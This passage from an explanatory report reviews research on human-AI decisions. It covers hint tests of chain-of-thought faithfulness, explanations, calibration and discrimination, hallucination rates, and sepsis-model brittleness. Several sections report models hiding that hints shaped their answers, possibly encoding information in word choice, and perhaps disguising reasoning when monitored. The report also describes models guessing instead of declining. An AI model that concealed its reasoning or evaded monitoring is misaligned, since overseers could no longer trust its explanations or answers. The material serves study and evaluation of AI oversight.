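4. For those cases only, a second AI model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this type in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The models in Young's newer test acknowledged them 69.7% of the time overall, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in that test, so the higher rates aren't clear evidence of progress. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher score to more explicit hints, a possibly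 updated model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

The choice of judge also affects the measured rate of acknowledgement. For hints about a professor's opinion, the main judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a method that began with a keyword search found it in 97.3%. Presumably the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion.

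The models' explanations were least likely to mention hints that applied social pressure. They mentioned 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that the model had chosen the same answer before. This matters for joint decisions because users often give such hints. A doctor who types that she suspects pneumonia may get back a diagnosis of pneumonia, with reasoning that cites only the symptoms, and mistake it for an independent second opinion.

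Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning that led to it. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts from Young's models but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 such cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them, and in neither place in 11.8%.

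Commercial models have similar problems. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added wrong hints to medical questions. ChatGPT followed them 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into a model's own reasoning, such as an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientists had misused his name. The paper reports that such insertions affected the models' outputs, but the models did not acknowledge their influence.

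Hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two others. A model may need the text as space for computation that the words don't describe. Researchers look for this by altering or cutting the text and checking whether the answer suffers as it should. A model may also hide information in its choice of words, in which case a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning would lower its performance.

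No leading developer publishes results from a full set of these tests. The results they do publish suggest that the strongest models' reasoning is becoming less useful to a reader. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios and that the model could do a much larger range of tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

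### What faithful explanations can and can't do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think that hint tests give too bleak a picture because they are designed to find failures and don't measure what explanations get right. They instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation.

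They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If predictions are right 70% of the time without it and 79% with it, the explanation has added 9 of the missing 30 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those a different, stronger model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

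However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Predicting a model's behaviour helps someone decide whether to buy it or how to regulate it, but a user with a single answer needs to know whether that answer is right. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not tell her, because it can accurately describe bad reasoning that led to a wrong answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts faulty reasoning and checks whether the model's answer follows from it, found no detectable relationship between faithfulness and accuracy after allowing for differences between models and tasks (a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31).

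### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. In their view, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer with less effort than working it out. They classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made the answer checkable. In the five where it did, people and AI together beat both the people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they failed to do so, and in the remaining three they did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations made answers checkable after the results were known.

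Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took more work to trace, and people who had them over-relied as much as people with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15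 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, which depends on how easy it is for people to check the answer and how much they lose by being wrong.

The maze is an unusually favourable case because the researchers built a visible flaw into every wrong answer. Even so, a path through a wall shows only that the AI's route is wrong, and the user must still find the right exit.

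When an AI cites a judgment in support of an argument, the citation helps a lawyer catch an invented case but does little to reveal that the AI cited cases selectively. The lawyer can find out in a minute whether the judgment exists and contains the quoted words. Deciding whether it supports the argument means reading it, and finding out whether a later court overruled it, or whether a stronger case points the other way, may mean doing the research again. Fok and Weld describe the same difficulty with a maze. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them proves little, and they expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

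An AI's reading of a medical image is harder still to check. An outline around a suspicious spot saves the radiologist from searching for it, but she must then decide whether the spot is cancer, which takes the same skill as before. Confirming the answer may require a biopsy or years of follow-up. Occasionally the outline exposes an error, for instance if a system for detecting lung cancer has marked something outside the lung. More often, according to Fok and Weld, a wrong answer comes with a credible reason. Even if the reason is bad, the diagnosis may be right, so a doctor who rejects the reason has to assess the image from the beginning.

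The effort needed to check an explanation also depends on who is checking it. A radiologist can compare each step of a written diagnosis with the scan and her own knowledge, while a patient reading the same text can judge little more than its tone.

### Relying on a track record instead

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could do so responsibly because they knew from experience what it did. If an AI's reliability is equally well measured, its users may not need to understand how the AI works either.

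Fok and Weld accept much of this, but they object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, since nobody can know that in advance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 99.999% of the time, and the person has no view of her own about a case. She should follow the AI, and that decision is sensible even if the AI turns out to be wrong. On their definition, reliance is appropriate when the user can expect the AI to do better than she would.

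The comparison with drugs works well for some systems. If a hospital uses one fixed version of a program for one narrow task, on patients like those in the trial, and tracks the results, it knows roughly how well the program works. It could reasonably prefer that program to a less accurate one that provides explanations.

The comparison with aspirin is weaker for a general-purpose language model. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and the old measurements may not apply to the new one. People also ask a chatbot about anything, including subjects it was never tested on, whereas regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Finally, a drug can't respond to being in a trial, but a model might. Davies and Bearman report that some newer models have become better at changing their written reasoning on request, which could help them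 disguise it when they detect monitoring.

Software that is accurate on average can still be wrong for a particular group, as the Johns Hopkins software was in its ratings of women with earlier breast surgery. With drugs, doctors deal with this problem partly by watching the patient and changing the prescription if she gets worse. But when an AI gives a wrong answer, there may be no visible sign of the error. For example, a lender who refuses a borrower on a model's advice never finds out that she would have repaid.

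A track record also doesn't show which answers are wrong. If an organisation relies on it alone, having a person approve each answer adds no accuracy unless that person can see something about the case that the record doesn't cover.

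## Confidence signals: what a system conveys about its own reliability

Some systems attach a confidence level to each answer, such as "80% sure". This number can be perfectly accurate without helping a user decide which answers to reject.

Suppose a system reports 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and 800 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But the 200 wrong answers have the same confidence score as the 800 right ones, so the user can't use the score to decide which answers to reject.

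Suppose another system, also right on 800 of 1,000 cases, reports 95% confidence on 800 cases and 20% on the other 200. If it is right on 760 of the 95% answers and 40 of the 20% answers, it is also perfectly calibrated. But a user who double-checks only its 200 low-confidence answers will review 160 of its 200 errors. This system has much better discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

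A system can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it displayed 99% confidence whenever it was right and 98% whenever it was wrong, its scores would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but a user who took them at face value would accept every answer.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

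ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

For example, if a system reports 90% confidence on 60 answers and gets 80% of them right, and reports 60% confidence on 40 answers and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A perfect score is zero. Because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident.

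For discrimination, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The system that always outputs 80% scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie, while the one that outputs either 95% or 20% scores 0.875.

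Developers can improve calibration fairly easily by rescaling. If answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, the display can show 70% instead. But any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. When Shi and colleagues rescaled their models' confidence scores, ECE fell on the pooled datasets but remained at 0.14–0.18 within individual datasets, and discrimination didn't necessarily improve. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

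Those figures are typical. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published AUROC values for language models on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. Out of 1,000 answers, fewer than 400 would be left. The same weakness limits confidence-based routing, in which software uses confidence scores to decide which cases a person should handle.

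### What users infer from wording and length

People who use a chatbot rarely see a confidence score, so they have to judge from the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information gets lost this way. They used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o, all now old models, and recorded the model's internal confidence in each answer. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with its explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

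The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The participants' calibration was also much worse than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the answers' reliability. Steyvers and colleagues call the first difference the discrimination gap and the second the calibration gap.

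The choice of questions may have widened the calibration gap. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. People who expected a chatbot's ordinary performance would have overestimated the models' accuracy. That doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". They also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations. But the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words.

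People respond to expressions of doubt, so a model could convey more by matching its wording to its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match. Both gaps narrowed, but when participants had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, the matched wording did not make them more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to do better. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the user can find a better one, such as by looking it up or asking a colleague.

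### How often models guess

A model can also convey doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this, with a method that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out. Models answer difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, without search or other tools. Their instructions say to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

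hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The calculation leaves out the questions that the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, and declined or gave partly right answers to the other half. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

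The firm also publishes an overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the hallucination rate, it allows a rough calculation of what happens on 100 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| Wrong | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Declined or partly right | 50 | 37 | 17 |
| Share wrong, counting only right and wrong answers | 4% | 7% | 21% |

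Of the three models, Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers and by far the most wrong ones. A user who can catch the errors by checking every answer might prefer it, while one who can't might prefer a model that declines half the questions.

Users can't make that choice if they don't know the rate. Many people presumably assume that a model would say so if it didn't know. On this test, that assumption is nearly correct for Gemini 4 Argon but wrong more than half the time for GPT-6.2 Astra. An answer from Argon is therefore good evidence that the model knows, while an answer from Astra is much weaker evidence, and the two may look the same on screen. The rate can also change when a developer updates a model, as it did from GPT-6 Astra (50%) to GPT-6.2 Astra (59%).

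These questions are hard by design, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower in everyday use, especially when a model can search the web. The late-2026 rates aren't comparable with those from 2025, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. The 2025 finding that higher accuracy doesn't make a model guess less still seems to hold. In that year's test, GPT-5 had the joint highest accuracy, at 39%, and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

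Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues' explanation that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give credit for right answers and don't penalize wrong ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that the consequences are wider for AI agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, gather more evidence, verify a result or ask for help. An overconfident agent may skip the check that would have revealed its mistake.

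### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance to 272 participants. Participants made better decisions when they were told how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which organisations often quote to tell users how reliable a system is, did not improve decisions.

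We would expect this from the difference between calibration and discrimination. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, as is the confidence of the system that always says "80%". Accuracy on similar cases varies from case to case, and because it is based on recorded outcomes, it can expose an error even when the system's confidence is high. At Johns Hopkins, for example, a display of how often "elevated" had meant cancer in similar patients would have warned radiologists about the extra false alarms among women with earlier breast surgery.

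Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn how far to rely on a system by seeing how it performs, not through explanation. The method needs enough earlier cases with known outcomes, and someone has to decide which cases count as similar. If the designers had grouped the Johns Hopkins patients only by age, the problem with earlier surgery would have stayed hidden.

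### When calibrated confidence still misleads

The theorem by Peng and colleagues showed that calibration alone doesn't guarantee a good result when a decision draws on the AI's confidence, which a user usually combines with her own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that a rational person is never less inclined to act when her own confidence or the AI's goes up. In some situations, every decision rule that fits this assumption does worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true frequency of the outcome.

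Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat each of 400 patients. For each patient, she is either doubtful or confident that treatment will help, and the AI puts the chance at 60% or 65%. Each of the four combinations covers 100 patients, and the table shows how many of them would benefit.

| | AI says 60% | AI says 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 55 | 40 |
| Doctor confident | 65 | 90 |
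| Average | 60 | 65 |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. The best policy is to treat everyone except the 100 patients in the top right cell, which gives 270 right decisions. But that means treating doubtful cases when the AI's estimate is 60% and refusing them when it is 65%, which no sensible doctor would do. A doctor who treats everyone makes 250 right decisions, and one who refuses all her doubtful cases makes 260.

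The AI's numbers are right only on average across the cases where the doctor is doubtful and those where she isn't. When she is doubtful, a higher number goes with a worse result. This can happen when the doctor has information the AI lacks, for example about a second illness that makes treatment risky for the patients who otherwise look most suitable.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further condition, human-alignment, which requires that the true frequency never fall when the person's confidence, the AI's confidence or both go up. If this holds exactly, some sensible way of combining the two is also the best possible, and if it nearly holds, the loss is small. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show 55% or 40% when the doctor was doubtful and 65%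 or 90% when she was confident. The system would have to ask for her confidence before showing its own.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, with 703 people playing an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. She then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change her guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards were shown so that players' confidence was more closely aligned with the AI's in some groups than in others. When a player's first guess was not the best one, she ended up with the best guess more often in the two better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points.

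The groups had seen differently biased samples of cards, however, so they differed in more than alignment. A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because its players saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's numbers using data on earlier players' confidence. This improved final guesses by only about two percentage points, and the evidence of improvement was weak for players whose first guess had been poor. The recalibration had removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough version might help more.

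The best signal also depends on whether the person will still have the AI later. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices learned to judge probabilities by practising with an AI that was about 94% accurate, then took a test without it. While practising, they saw the AI's confidence displayed in one of three ways. The display best calibrated to the model was not necessarily the best for teaching people to calibrate their own judgement. A hospital that uses the same software to advise radiologists and to train new ones might therefore need two different displays.

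## Brittleness: failures outside training conditions, and why users miss them

Track records and confidence scores describe how well a system does on cases like those it has already handled. Its accuracy may drop sharply on other cases, and users often miss the change, partly because they learned how much to trust the system from the familiar ones.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that uses each hospital patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

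Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model's AUROC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it flagged 18% of all patients. About seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. Of the 843 it flagged correctly, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the alarm added little for most of the others.

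Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65. Brittleness doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two sides scored the model differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

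### Distribution shift, shortcuts and drift

Epic had built the model on data from three health care organisations that didn't include Michigan, so using it there introduced a distribution shift. A model learns which signs go with sepsis among the patients in its training data. In a hospital with sicker patients, the same signs often have other causes and are weaker evidence of sepsis. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues found that the model's performance varied across nine networked hospitals. They suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

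A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what its designers wanted it to detect. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an order predicts a sepsis diagnosis very well, but only after someone has considered sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a lactate test.

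| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which is the one that matters to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed anything, the model did slightly worse than chance. A hospital that looked only at the first row would think the alarm worked well. Some of the drop between the rows may have a different cause, since earlier predictions draw on fewer test results and would be harder for any model.

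Drift is a change over time in the cases a system meets or in what its inputs mean. The out-of-date alarm threshold of the London mammography system, described earlier, is one example. A system can also cause drift itself. A sepsis alarm may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to decide who had a suspected infection. More of the flagged patients then count as septic, so the model appears more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, call this a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. They checked for it at four health systems and found that sepsis rates had not changed after a new model arrived, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

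### How far newer systems have improved

That new model was Epic's second version, released in 2022. Epic redesigned it in response to the earlier criticisms and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits, and the new version did better at every site. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

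The model's performance still varied between health systems. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. The model did worst at the two specialist centres, which had the most complicated patients. All four health systems had tuned it first, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning.

The choice of measure also affects how good the model looks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many evaluations judge each patient as a whole, for instance by their highest score, but a nurse has to respond to the scores as they come. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and there were 24 to 69 alerts for each correct one.

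An improved version also helps only the hospitals that install it. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

General-purpose language models have learned from a much wider range of cases than a sepsis model, so fewer questions are unfamiliar to them. But small changes to an ordinary question can still change their answers. In the 2026 tests, wrong medical hints did this, and so did swapping the sexes in a driving dilemma.

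This kind of unevenness is harder for users to anticipate. If a heart-sound classifier comes with a note that it was trained on recordings from children and young adults, a doctor knows to be careful about relying on it for a 70-year-old patient. Chatbot users get no such warning, and the questions a chatbot gets wrong may look much like those it gets right.

### Why users expect errors in the wrong places

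In 2022 the National Academies committee expected that AI would remain unable to work alone in many novel situations, and that people would have to manage it carefully. People can only do this if they can recognise a novel situation, or at least guess where the system is likely to fail.

People judge where a language model will succeed by generalising from what they have seen it get right or wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but they did not match the models' actual strengths. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

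A plausible reason is that a weak model makes enough visible mistakes to put people off, while people come to trust a strong one and then extend that trust too far. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a better model doesn't remove users' habit of extending trust too far.

The habit of checking only the hard cases works well with other people, because a colleague who can diagnose a difficult case can nearly always diagnose an easy one. But a machine may fail on cases that people find easy, so a user who relaxes on those cases may accept an error that she would never have made herself.

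Evidence on whether people become more careful with unfamiliar cases is discouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes two earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues suggested that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone on cases unlike the training data, because the AI is less accurate there and people have more to contribute. But Chiang and Yin found that people relied on the AI more in such cases, even though it was less accurate. These findings are compatible, because a less accurate AI leaves more errors for people to correct, but they can only correct the errors they notice.

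### How an average hides the danger

A hypothetical example shows how little of this appears in an overall score. Suppose a system is right on 95% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and 4% of all cases are unfamiliar. Working alone, its user would be right on 80% of each kind. The table gives the errors in 10,000 cases.

| | Errors on 9,600 familiar cases | Errors on 400 unfamiliar cases | Overall accuracy |
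|---|---|---|---|
| She always follows the system | 480 | 200 | 93.2% |
| She overrides it on unfamiliar cases | 480 | 80 | 94.4% |

Overriding the system on unfamiliar cases cuts the error rate on those cases from 50% to 20% but raises overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. In a trial of 500 cases, that is about six fewer errors, which could easily be mistaken for chance. If the unfamiliar cases are also the dangerous ones, such as a rare poisoning, the overall score barely reflects how much harm the overrides prevent.

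Overriding the system improves accuracy only if the user can identify unfamiliar cases well enough. If she overrides a random 4% of cases, accuracy falls to 92.7%, because the system handles most of them better than she does. Overriding an unfamiliar case raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, and overriding a familiar one lowers it by 15. Her overrides therefore improve accuracy as long as more than one in three of them are on unfamiliar cases.

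She will be slow to learn this from her own experience. About four of her first 100 cases will be unfamiliar, and the system will be right on about two of them. If the system then moves to a place where 20% of cases are unfamiliar, always following it gives 86% accuracy, while overriding it on the unfamiliar cases gives 92%.

### Joint Activity Testing with nurses

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, have developed a method called Joint Activity Testing to show differences in performance that averages hide. They observe people working with an AI on cases where it performs well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each separately. Their 2025 AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describes a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses.

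Participants each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI annotations marking the relevant parts of the patient's data, or with both. Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who weren't.

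Participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated the two kinds of patient unaided, so a loss of 100% means they no longer separated them at all, and a larger loss means they worried more about the wrong patients.

The ranges cover only the most accurate and most misleading predictions, so they don't show whether the tool would help overall. If 5% of predictions were of the most misleading kind and the rest of the most accurate kind, the midpoints of the ranges would give an average gain of about 52%. An evaluator who saw only that average would approve the tool without learning that it badly misled nurses in one case out of 20.

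When the algorithm's predictions were misleading, nurses misjudged cases they found easy when working alone, even though they could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results throughout. Pairing nurses with the algorithm had seemed promising because it struggled with those cases. Annotating the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data contradicted it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which "swept everything else away", according to Rayo in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

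The researchers think the AI's prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient. They don't think the nurses were lazy or consciously left the decision to the AI. If they are right, making answers easier to check, which worked in the maze experiments, may help less here, because the nurses already had what they needed to check the prediction.

Most participants were students. Experienced intensive care nurses might be better at resisting a bad prediction, although the researchers say that years of experience don't reliably indicate who will be. The researchers also have a stake in the method because they are developing software for it. They acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm by itself.

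### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The nurses saw good and bad predictions within one short set of cases. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system works well at first and then breaks down. Their 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students.

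Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before listening. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice.

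Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided, so they corrected some of its errors and adopted others. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, and participants accepted 42% of them. With only two possible answers, anyone who noticed this could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite each time.

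Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Having participants answer before they saw the advice, a remedy that a later section examines, didn't help. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52%, and those who saw the advice first scored 65%. The accuracy of the first group's initial answers had not fallen significantly, which means that many of them must have abandoned correct answers. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in each block, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that answering first protects people from a failing system.

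Schlicker and colleagues noticed that participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. That would be reasonable in any single case. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 22 cases in 100, and the AI will be right in 19 of them. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore defer to the AI in nearly every disagreement.

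The number of disagreements is the warning sign. If the AI is always wrong, the same doctor will disagree with it on eight recordings out of ten, when she should expect about two. To notice this, she has to keep count and be willing to question the advertised figure. Participants also received no feedback on their answers as they went along, and doctors often receive none in practice.

In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch could have confused people, but those who decided first heard and saw the same material before giving their initial answers, and their accuracy held up. A more serious limitation is that the AI always got worse in the same order and very quickly. A real malfunction might be slower, or come and go, and would probably be harder to spot.

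### When an update moves the errors

An update can move a system's errors to cases where its users have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor may now make worse decisions about them.

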